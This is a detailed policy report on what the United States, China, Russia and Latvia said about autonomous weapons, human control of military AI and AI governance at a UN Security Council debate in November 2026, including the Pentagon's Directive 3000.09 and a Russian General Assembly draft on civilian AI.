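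She also warned that AI decision-support systems could produce targeting decisions that violate the laws of war on a large scale. These programs only recommend targets to an officer, so they would fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If a program proposes several hundred targets a day to a staff that can properly check thirty, the army has to leave most of them alone or approve strikes on unverified targets. Spoljaric said that technology companies, like governments, have a responsibility to help make battlefields safer for civilians.

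## What did the United States say?

Searches found no text or news report of a US statement at the debate on 24 November 2026, and no name for the US speaker. The UN live page that Global Issues republished contains no US statement, and Xinhua covered only Guterres. The website of the US mission to the UN has its September speech to the Security Council about AI, so the November statement may be there too.

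By November 2026 the United States had rejected global governance of AI and opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its own policy on such weapons required human judgment but didn't require a person to approve each attack. The US delegate may or may not have repeated these positions to the Council.

### The September speech to the Council

On 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States at a Council meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI models. At the same meeting, the heads of the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to set safeguards. Kratsios said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share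 in the technology's benefits.

The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised the US position as a rejection of any push toward international controls. Kratsios's quoted words are a little narrower. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Russian state broadcaster RT, in *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), reports that he also said the United States was committed to diplomacy and dialogue and was taking steps to develop AI safely. He was therefore willing to discuss AI with other governments, but not to give an international body authority over it. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow deal between the United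 States and China on AI incidents, which fits this position.

President Donald Trump had been blunter the day before, when he told the General Assembly that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). His reasons were economic and strategic. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. This is a good argument against rules that only American companies would follow, but a weaker one against rules that would slow China equally.

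Both speeches were in line with earlier US positions. At Korea's debate in September 2025, Kratsios had told the Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members of the Scientific Panel on AI. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" at a summit in Washington and said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He wanted free-market economies to form partnerships instead.

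The United States had in effect refused Guterres's request for a multilateral framework with independent oversight two months before he put it to the Council. This record is much weaker evidence of the US position on weapons, because the September meeting was about frontier AI and the reports of Kratsios's speech don't mention autonomous weapons. A government can refuse a world regulator for AI and still accept a treaty on one class of weapon, just as countries banned chemical weapons without setting up a world regulator for chemistry. The United States opposes both, but has separate reasons for opposing a weapons treaty.

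### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

US policy is set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Whether the department has changed it since then is unconfirmed. (Congress requires the department to report any change within 30 days, so a revision should leave a trace there.)

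The directive defines autonomous weapons much as UN delegates do, and doesn't ban the weapons. It mainly requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the United States explained that the word was deliberately flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. It also distinguished judgment from control. If an operator presses a button by reflex each time a machine recommends a strike, the operator controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment.

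That is a fair criticism of the strict reading of human control, because the officer with ten seconds for each recommendation would satisfy it. By contrast, a commander who sends a drone to hunt rocket launchers in a forest might spend an hour studying who uses the area, what the drone can recognise and when it should return. US policy would allow that drone if it passed the required tests and reviews. But the commander's judgment ends at launch, and the commander may never find out if loggers drive into the forest twenty minutes later.

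The directive addresses some of this risk through technical requirements. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise break off or request further instructions from an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it. Designers must minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures. None of this guarantees that the drone will recognise a timber lorry, but the department should at least know how often it fails to before buying any drones.

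Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must agree each time. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon:

| Example | What selects the target | Senior approval needed? |
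|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a vehicle an officer has chosen | A person | No |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision | Software | No |
| A jammer that disrupts enemy equipment without physical force | Software | No |
| A drone that searches a forest for rocket launchers and attacks them | Software | Yes |

The exemption for defensive guns applies only when they target objects such as missiles and drones, so a gun that selected people as targets would need senior approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the weapon must still pass a legal review. Congress requires annual reports until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

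### Military AI outside the directive

The directive does not cover most military AI, such as programs that only recommend targets to an officer. The department has had general ethical principles for AI since 2020, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster. He also told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts with AI suppliers.

Anthropic rejected that term and refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Roytburg calls rare. The dispute shows that the department wanted the law and its own policies to set the limits and would not let a supplier add more, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to use Anthropic's models in autonomous weapons. The United States takes a similar view of limits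 that other governments want to add by treaty.

The Trump administration has also been less willing than its predecessor to endorse voluntary principles. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023 and backed a non-binding text at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed non-binding principles, but the United States did not. It has not rejected all voluntary texts, and in November it proposed a non-binding document in Geneva.

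US policy on nuclear weapons was already close to what Guterres asked for. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. This goes further than a promise that a human will make the final decision, because it also covers the information that reaches the president. In a defence law of December 2024, Congress said that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out such a decision. A US delegate could therefore have endorsed Guterres's point without changing American policy, but there is no evidence that one did.

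### The case that existing law is enough

The United States bases its argument on the duties that the laws of war impose on people, whatever weapons they use. A commander must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Sending a drone into a forest full of loggers is already illegal if the commander has no good reason to believe it can tell a launcher from a lorry. On this view, a treaty that repeated these duties would add nothing, and one that went further would forbid some attacks that are lawful today.

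National weapons reviews are meant to catch problems earlier. Before the Pentagon acquires a weapon, its lawyers ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, would cause unnecessary suffering or is banned by a specific treaty. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol that requires such reviews, but has conducted them as policy since the 1970s.

In a second paper from 2018, the United States supported its claim that autonomy can protect civilians by citing munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, which leave fewer live explosives for farmers and children to find. Better sensors may also help a weapon hit the right vehicle. A broad ban could prevent armies from using such improvements. The paper shows that some autonomous functions are useful, which few treaty supporters would dispute, but not that every autonomous weapon is safer than the alternative. A treaty could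 still allow the useful functions.

In 2023 the United States joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles prohibited only weapons that no army could use lawfully anyway, such as those bound to strike civilians indiscriminately. The United States has resisted new legal limits beyond these prohibitions.

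### How treaty supporters can reply

Governments that want a treaty generally agree that the laws of war already apply. In February 2023 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. They said meaningful human control was needed to keep people and states accountable.

The best argument for their position is that existing law is too general to answer the questions that autonomous weapons raise. It requires a commander to take feasible precautions, but doesn't specify how well the commander must understand the software or how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision. Lawyers in two countries could review the same forest drone under the same law, and one team could approve a two-hour patrol while the other approved two weeks. Most governments don't publish such reviews,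 so other countries might never learn of the difference. The US standard of "appropriate" judgment leaves the same questions open, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without consulting other countries.

The United States has accepted at least once, in the case of blinding lasers, that a new treaty can settle a question that general law and national reviews left open. The laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether this covered lasers designed to blind soldiers. US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that such lasers were lawful. In 1995 the United States changed its policy and supported a protocol banning them, which it joined in 2009.

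The comparison with blinding lasers is limited because they are devices with a specific purpose, while autonomy is a function that software can add to almost any weapon. A carelessly drafted ban could cover the gun that protects a ship from missiles, or miss a drone whose maker claims that a human "supervises" it. This is a good reason to draft carefully and to regulate how armies use the weapons as well as which ones they own. It doesn't show that drafting is impossible, particularly since the Pentagon has written definitions and exemptions for its own use.

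Treaty supporters can also point out that the United States already accepts much of the substance of a treaty. The directive's limits on time and area, and its requirement that a weapon break off when it cannot keep to them, resemble the elements that the Geneva experts adopted by consensus in September. Making those elements binding would require few changes to American practice and would impose the same duties on any other country that joined. The United States could answer that Russia or China might stay out, or join and cheat. But a non-binding document has the same weakness, and it gives other countries even less basis for holding a country that cheats to account.

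The American objection to prohibitions is more substantial. The Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve them, so the ban the ICRC wants would require the United States to give up a military option it has deliberately kept open.

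## What did China say?

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Council on 24 November 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. He also said that countries should not overstretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers, and that the UN should be the main forum for governing new technology. The two news reports found on his speech do not mention autonomous weapons or a treaty. China wants to ban some autonomous weapons, but it defines the ones it would ban very narrowly.

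A search found no full text of the speech. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered it in English in *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) and at greater length in Chinese. The English article leaves out human control, help for the Global South and the need to give diplomacy time, all of which are in the Chinese report. Both reports may leave out other points, so Fu may have spoken about autonomous weapons without either report mentioning it.

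### The speech of 24 November

Fu said AI and unmanned systems could become tools for keeping the peace or drivers of conflict, depending on whether people use and govern them responsibly. The term "unmanned systems" covers much more than autonomous weapons, including drones that a person steers throughout. Peacekeepers can fly such a drone unarmed along a ceasefire line to look for violations, and a militia can buy the same model and drop grenades from it.

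He argued that all countries share the security risks of new technology and should therefore share its benefits. Xinhua quotes him as saying that states must protect every country's right to peaceful technology and avoid "overstretching the concept of national security, erecting technological barriers, and inciting bloc confrontation". He does not name a country in either report, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, citing their military uses.

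China has made this complaint before. In the speech *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言* (Li, 2020), Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, condemned "technological decoupling" and a "technological cold war". He also wanted export controls that all countries would join, to keep dangerous technology away from terrorists. China therefore accepts some trade restrictions but objects to those that a few countries impose on others.

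A chip seller often can't tell whether a buyer will use its chips for peaceful or military purposes, because the same processors can plan delivery routes or train software that recognises tanks. China has made a similar judgment about its own products, and since September 2023 it has restricted exports of some drones and drone parts on national security grounds.

Fu wanted richer countries to help the Global South catch up and use technology to skip stages of development. The reports mention no new money or programme. He also said the UN should be the main channel for governing technology and should help states reach widely accepted rules and standards. His position is much closer than the US position to Guterres's request for a multilateral framework. However, neither report mentions him endorsing independent oversight.

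Fu opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. The reports give no examples. The principle could apply to a drone strike across a border or to a foreign campaign of fabricated videos before an election. The UN Charter already prohibits such a strike, whatever technology the attacker uses, unless it is in self-defence or the Council has authorised it. Governments disagree much more about when online activity becomes interference, and Fu's reported remarks don't specify when it does.

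His last substantive point was that new technology has greatly shortened the time between receiving information and acting on it, so governments should show more restraint in a crisis and leave enough time for mediation. Suppose a navy's software predicts that a rival's ships are about to attack and recommends striking first. If the admiral has four minutes to decide, diplomats won't have time to find out whether the ships are only on exercise. The reports contain no proposal for gaining time, but the confidence-building measures Guterres wanted would help.

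### Human control in China's earlier statements

Besides his remark about human control, Fu called for addressing AI's "inherent and derivative" risks. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model that behaves unpredictably, while derivative risks come from its wider effects on society. He also spoke of terrorists using new technology and of disinformation disrupting peace processes. As reported, he spoke about human control of AI in general and did not specify how much control China thinks a commander must have over a weapon.

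Fu had been more specific on 23 September, when France, then the Council's president, convened the meeting at which Kratsios spoke for the United States. According to Xinhua, Fu said countries should be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI, and should avoid an arms race and strategic miscalculation. He opposed using it for indiscriminate attacks or against civilians, and said people must always have the final decision.

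Most of this restates existing law or is too general to test. The demand that people make the final decision is more substantial, but it fits both the strict and the looser reading of human control.

The September speech was also harsher about the United States, again apparently without naming it. Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026) reports that Fu accused some major powers of forming exclusive "small circles" to monopolise technology and seek "digital hegemony". He warned that rival blocs would produce incompatible standards and systems, endangering global security. He encouraged countries to share open-source AI, which would also benefit the Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. The News International adds that China wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight.

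At the same meeting, Fu promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China initiated, and invited more countries to join. China can argue that the organisation supports the UN's work, but the organisation also gives Beijing a second forum, where China is likely to have more influence.

China also discussed control over machines in two other statements in 2026. At Greece's maritime debate on 29 October, Fu asked countries to guard against "loss of control over autonomous systems", according to Xinhua's *China calls for efforts to ensure emerging technologies better serve maritime security* (2026). Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, made the clearest statement about weapons at UN talks on military AI on 15 June. He said all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese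 Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Taken literally, "at all times" would rule out a drone that flies beyond radio contact, though "relevant" leaves room for exceptions.

China had also accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons before Guterres asked for it in November. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people must keep control over the decision to use them.

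### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

China divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable systems, which it would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which it would regulate. It set out this distinction in a 2022 working paper for the CCW's expert group, using criteria much like those it had proposed in 2018. China may have revised the criteria since then, but this is unconfirmed.

The paper lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Suppose, for example, that an army releases a hundred small armed drones over a town to attack anyone carrying a rifle. Each drone finds its own targets. An operator can recall them all by radio, and their recognition software doesn't change during the flight.

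| China's criterion | Meaning | Do the drones meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Arguably not, because an operator can recall them |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, situation or target | No, because they look for rifles |
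| Evolution | The weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No |

The drones clearly meet only the first criterion, so China's ban would not cover them, even though no person chooses whom they kill. They could attack a shopkeeper guarding his store, or a soldier trying to surrender with a rifle still on his shoulder. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover them because they target people.

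The paper says the five characteristics are not the only ones, so it is somewhat unclear how to apply the list. Meeting one criterion can't be enough, since almost every weapon is lethal. The natural reading is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five. On that reading, a ban would cover a machine that kills indiscriminately, cannot be switched off and keeps acquiring abilities nobody foresaw.

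A weapon outside the ban is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war. It may still be highly autonomous. People might be able to suspend the rifle-hunting drones while the radio link works. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can suspend them, so they are no longer acceptable. But they don't count as unacceptable either, because they still attack only people with rifles and don't evolve. The paper doesn't explain what rule would apply to weapons that fall between its two categories.

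### The objection that the definition is too narrow

Critics object that China proposes to ban a weapon no army would want. A machine that attacks regardless of target and can't be stopped would be as dangerous to the soldiers who launched it as to the enemy. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, and under China's definition such a weapon could fall outside the new ban if it had an off switch. The ban is therefore even narrower than the draft articles that the United States and its allies proposed in 2023, which covered any autonomous weapon that no army could use lawfully.

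Another problem with the criterion on evolution is that inspectors could hardly test for it. It covers only learned abilities that go beyond human expectations, so inspectors couldn't predict them and may discover them only after the weapon has used them. An army could also avoid the criterion by retraining its drones at base every night and freezing the software before each flight.

In April 2018 China said at the Geneva talks that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, called this "strategic ambiguity" and pointed out that China's air force had announced a competition for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. China gives up very little by supporting such a ban, because it could keep working on nearly every weapon it might want. This doesn't prove bad faith, since governments often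 develop weapons while negotiating about them.

### China's reasons

China has argued in Geneva that states need to agree on the subject before they write rules for it. In its 2018 paper, China also warned against setting premises in advance that might hold back AI development. This warning is consistent with Fu's defence of every country's right to peaceful technology. A broad definition could discourage engineers from working on navigation and image recognition technology with mainly civilian uses.

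Li proposed a similar order of work in 2020. He wanted an authoritative body to assess the military prospects and risks of new technologies first, so that governments could use the assessment to explore negotiating international norms. Assessing first could prevent badly drafted rules, but armies are already using the technology, and a government that wanted no rules could keep asking for more study.

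A better defence of the narrow definition is that it addresses a real danger, people losing control of a machine. Three of the five criteria concern that danger: the weapon acts without people, they can't stop it, and it develops in ways they didn't expect. Critics are mostly worried about a weapon that works as designed and still kills the wrong person. China has to address that risk through its rules for acceptable weapons.

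China's requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time would, on its face, prohibit autonomous weapons from operating out of contact. The Pentagon's directive allows this if the weapon finishes within the intended time and area. A treaty that made China's requirement binding might therefore restrict more weapons than China's ban would. Such a treaty would also be hard to enforce, since an inspector can confirm that a drone has a radio receiver but not that its operator will be able to reach it in a battle.

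China has supported a treaty in principle since 2016, when it called for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons like the one on blinding lasers. But it has not pressed for negotiations to begin, and it abstained in October 2026 when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted to request them. Shen said in June that any framework for military AI should have universal participation and rest on consensus. A treaty that willing states negotiated without Russia and the United States would not meet those conditions.

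## What did Russia say?

Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, told the Council that technology had changed radically but that the main supports of international security had not. The supports he named were the UN Charter, international law, the laws of war, the responsibility of states, the political settlement of conflicts and multilateral cooperation. He said that neither AI nor unmanned systems nor modern data processing could build bridges between the parties to a conflict.

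These remarks come from *Небензя подчеркнул актуальность опор международной безопасности* (2026), a short article in which the Russian news site Lenta.ru quotes the website of Russia's UN mission. The mission lists the speech under 24 November on its Russian-language news page. Lenta.ru reports nothing from the speech about autonomous weapons, binding rules or Ukraine, so what Nebenzia said about them, if anything, is unconfirmed. Lenta.ru adds that Russia will not accept a freeze of the conflict in Ukraine, but Nebenzia had said that earlier, not in this speech.

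Russia had explained its position on military AI more fully in September, when it told the Council that other forums should handle the subject. It also opposes new law on autonomous weapons. On the day of the debate, it won a General Assembly committee vote on a draft resolution about AI, but the draft covers only civilian uses.

### Technology and peace talks

Nebenzia's remark about building bridges is similar to Guterres's statement at the same meeting that technology cannot replace the trust on which peacemaking depends. Events in eastern Ukraine offer some support for this view. From 2014, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe flew drones over the front line there and filmed heavy weapons where the ceasefire agreement banned them, but the shooting continued. The monitoring mission closed in 2022, after Russia refused to extend its mandate.

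Technology can still help negotiators who want an agreement. In Libya, UN mediators used AI software to put questions to hundreds of people online and group their answers, so that delegates could learn what the public would accept. Nebenzia's reported words don't rule out such uses.

In March 2022 the General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a violation of the Charter, which the Russian representative appealed to in this debate. Russia says it acted in self-defence. The vote damages Russia's credibility on the Charter, but it doesn't make his statement wrong, and governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could also accept the statement.

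### Russia's case against the Council as a forum

Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy ambassador, said at France's meeting on AI on 23 September that Western countries dominate the Council and want to strengthen their lead in AI, so they would probably try to impose a self-serving approach on everyone else. He said Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to make themselves heard. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported his speech in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Russia had already warned the Council against imposing Western-led rules, according to a UN press release from December 2024, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

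Repkin is right that the Council underrepresents some regions. Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members but only three of the Council's 15 seats, none of them permanent. However, the West could not have imposed anything on the Council of 2026, because a resolution needs nine votes and Russia can veto it. Six members were NATO allies (Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia, the United Kingdom and the United States), eight came from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and the last was Russia.

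Russia has a better argument about the agenda. France, Greece and Latvia presided over the Council in three successive months, and all three held meetings on new technology. Russia can't veto the choice of theme, and a government that keeps framing the discussion may gradually influence what others regard as normal. But Russia and China also get turns as president, and open debates are among the Council's more inclusive formats.

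Repkin also criticised the international summits on responsible military AI, saying that Western states hold them behind closed doors and don't invite most developing countries. Fewer than half of the UN's members attended the summit in A Coruña in February 2026. But Kenya and Singapore were among the co-hosts of the 2024 summit in Seoul, so these meetings are not purely Western. His objection is to the summits, and moving the discussion to the UN would partly address it.

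His other main argument was that AI is too complex for a general political body. He wanted states to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks in the Global Mechanism, a new UN forum on information security, and military AI in the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons. Specialists in Geneva have spent years on definitions that may be new to Council diplomats, and a hurried Council text could contradict their work.

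This division leaves out most military AI, including programs that recommend targets to an officer or analyse missile warnings for a nuclear command post. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue don't cover it either, because they deal only with civilian AI. Some questions also belong to the Council under any division of labour, such as whether its own peacekeepers may use facial recognition at a checkpoint. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes AI and other new technologies as reshaping how conflicts develop, and the Council's main job is to deal with conflicts.

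Repkin praised the expert group's consensus report of early September as proof that the Geneva forum works. He said it contained a working definition of autonomous weapons, common understandings about international law and parameters for human control. He advised states not to undermine this work and promised that Russia would stay active in it. Two months after the report, Russia blocked the agenda of the CCW's review conference. Russia can say that it never promised to negotiate a treaty, but blocking the agenda makes it harder for Russia to tell other governments to take their concerns to Geneva.

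Repkin said Russia had no objection in principle to a dialogue among governments on military AI, provided that it was inclusive and worked by consensus. Consensus would give Russia a veto in any new forum as well.

### Existing law and human control

Russia has argued for years that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In its contribution to a 2024 UN report, it said it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions on them or for adapting the law. The United States reaches much the same conclusion, but Russia has gone further in presenting human operators as a source of danger. In a 2019 working paper, Russia argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, mental or physical condition, and ethical, religious or moral views.

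The point about fatigue is plausible, since a drone pilot in the eleventh hour of a shift may mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and software does not get tired. The point about moral views is much weaker. Some soldiers commit atrocities because of what they believe, but others refuse to fire on a crowd for the same reason. The law relies on such refusals, since soldiers must disobey orders that are plainly criminal, whereas an autonomous weapon would carry them out.

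Russia has also defined these weapons narrowly. Its papers for the Geneva talks describe them as unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that operate without any operator involvement. The drone that hunts rocket launchers destroys itself in the attack, so it is arguably a munition and might fall outside that definition. Russia has since joined the consensus on the September report, which follows the usual definition.

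On human control, Repkin told the Council in September that states decide at the national level what form it should take. He gave several examples:

- making a system more reliable and resistant to faults
- reducing the types of target it may attack
- limiting how long, how widely and on what scale it operates
- intervening in time and deactivating it

No item on this list requires a person to approve an attack. The forest drone would satisfy the second and third items because it targets only launchers, in one strip of forest, for two hours. Repkin also presented the items as possible methods and did not say that a state must use all of them. A government could apparently choose only the first, reliability, which does not give anyone control over the machine. A very reliable drone will do what its programmers intended even if the officer who launched it learns that there are children in the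 forest and wants to recall it.

Repkin added that states should find and reduce errors in algorithms and data, and take steps to prevent violations of international law. Russia accepts that AI carries risks, but he complained that France's concept note covered only those risks. He cited reliability, safety and speed as AI's advantages.

If each government controls its own weapons, other countries may never learn what it has decided, which is also a drawback of national weapons reviews. Anyone can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and criticise its exemptions, but Russia has published no rules of comparable detail. A treaty could set a common limit on how long a weapon may search for targets, or require members to disclose their own limits. Russia can reply that no army will reveal how its weapons work during a war, and that an enemy who knows the time limit can hide until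 it expires. This is a reasonable objection to publishing exact figures, but states could still agree that there must be a limit.

Russia once took a different view of whether general principles are enough. In the 1860s its army developed a rifle bullet that exploded on contact with a human body. The Russian government did not want any army to use it, including its own, and invited other states to St Petersburg to discuss a ban. Their declaration of 1868 stated the general principle that weapons should not uselessly aggravate suffering, and applied it by prohibiting explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. A weight in grams is far easier to agree on than a definition of autonomy. But Russia sought the declaration because it thought a new weapon needed a new rule, and the declaration is one of the founding texts of the laws of war that Nebenzia invoked.

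### The resolution on civilian AI

On 24 November, the day of the Council debate, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft and that it excludes military uses of AI. The draft would therefore not restrict any weapons, including autonomous ones.

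The draft has 13 paragraphs. It supports the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and says that states must respect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The sixth paragraph caused much of the disagreement, according to *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site SecurityLab. That paragraph would recognise that open-source software, open models and open data can strengthen "digital sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to run its digital systems without depending on foreign companies or governments.

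Developers of an open model let others download the numbers that make up the trained system. A health ministry could use such a model on its own servers to summarise patients' records without sending them to a company abroad. If that company raised its prices or its government imposed sanctions, the ministry could keep using the model. It would still need computers, electricity and skilled staff, so the draft also encourages training programmes and wider access to computing power. SecurityLab points out that developers often publish the model while keeping the training data secret.

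SecurityLab and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) report these positions:

| State | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Objected | The draft favours particular technologies and puts self-reliance above a wide choice of products and partners |
| United Kingdom | Objected | Each state should choose its own models, and the text lacked consensus |
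| Ireland, for the EU | Objected | The draft departs from an earlier commitment and pre-empts a separate UN process on digital policy |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Objected | Mainly procedural |
| Japan | Against | Concern about reopening or duplicating existing UN processes |
| Norway, Paraguay, Switzerland | Against | None reported |
| China | Supported | The UN should keep the central role in governing AI |
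| Cuba | Vote not reported | Developing countries need a real part in making AI and its rules |
| Mexico | In favour | Asked states to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secure funding for poorer countries to take part in the second Dialogue |

The American objection to the sixth paragraph seems overstated. The paragraph recognises that open models *can* help, depending on each country's conditions and priorities, but it doesn't tell anyone to use them. The Trump administration's own AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models.

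The procedural objection is stronger. The Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote. The United States and the United Kingdom complained that Russia's draft went beyond the agreed procedure by writing selected results of the first Dialogue into a resolution. If any majority can do this, governments may become more guarded in a forum meant for open discussion. Russia denied that its text duplicated existing processes.

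Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian deputy ambassador, said that Western states were using tricks to delay important decisions. He said the supporters want to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti's report, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), the sponsors stress that chosen states or companies must not monopolize AI. Russia has its own interest in this, because Western sanctions have restricted its access to advanced chips and software since 2022 but can hardly stop anyone from downloading an open model.

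Russia was also content to win by majority here, although Repkin had insisted on consensus for talks on military AI. Many of its opponents were arguably inconsistent too. They use majority votes in the Assembly to press for negotiations on autonomous weapons, but complained that Russia's draft divided the members.

### The count and the final vote

Kommersant and SecurityLab give the result as 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, agrees on the votes for and against but gives 47 abstentions. It reports the same number for a trade resolution at the same meeting, so it may have copied the figure from one vote to the other. But 47 abstentions would bring the total to 183, which matches the number of states recorded in another vote that day. A search did not find the UN release, so no UN source has confirmed either figure. EconoTimes also dates the vote to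 25 November, but Kommersant published its report when it was still the evening of the 24th in New York.

The discrepancy does not affect the outcome, because abstentions do not count towards the majority. With either figure, fewer than half of the states that took part voted for the draft.

Kommersant reported in its headline that Russia had secured the resolution's adoption, but the committee only recommends texts to the full General Assembly, which was due to consider this one in December. The Assembly usually considers the committee's drafts in mid-December or later, and no report of a final vote had appeared by 5 December.

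## What did Latvia and the other European members say?

President Edgars Rinkēvičs delivered Latvia's national statement while chairing the debate. The text is on his website in Latvian. Searches found no English version or news report of the speech, so Latvia's positions on human control, a treaty and the war in Ukraine are unconfirmed. Searches also found no statements by Denmark, France, Greece, the United Kingdom or the European Union, though these may well be on the websites of the countries' UN missions. The names of their speakers are also unconfirmed.

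Before the debate, the European members disagreed about binding rules. The table shows their earlier positions, which may have changed by 24 November.

| Member | Human control | Rules on autonomous weapons or military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Humans at the core of AI governance (2025) | Agreed principles for military AI (2025) |
| Denmark | Appropriate human control (2023) | Ban weapons wholly outside human control and regulate the rest (2023) |
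| France | No life-or-death decisions by fully autonomous machines (2019) | Same as Denmark (2023) |
| Greece | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" (2022) | Ban only weapons that no army could use lawfully (2023) |
| European Union | Peace and security must remain human responsibilities (apparently 2025) | Unconfirmed |

### Latvia and the evidence from Ukraine

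According to its heading, Rinkēvičs made his statement on behalf of Latvia, so it is not a summary of the Council's views. He began by thanking Guterres for his address, a normal courtesy that doesn't show that Latvia supports the treaty Guterres asked for.

Rinkēvičs had chaired an emergency Council meeting on the war in Ukraine the day before the debate, the Latvian president's office announced in *TIEŠRAIDE* (2026). On 28 October he had joined an online meeting of leaders on AI safety, where he stressed the risks to democracy and the information space, according to the office's *Valsts prezidents uzsver mākslīgā intelekta iespējamos riskus informatīvajai telpai un demokrātijai* (2026).

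The best available evidence of Latvia's views is foreign minister Baiba Braže's speech to the Council in September 2025. She argued that the value of military AI depends on who uses it and why. It could support self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, as in Ukraine, she said, or be part of an aggressor's arsenal, as in Russia. She concluded that states should make AI safer and develop it responsibly, but "should not halt the progress".

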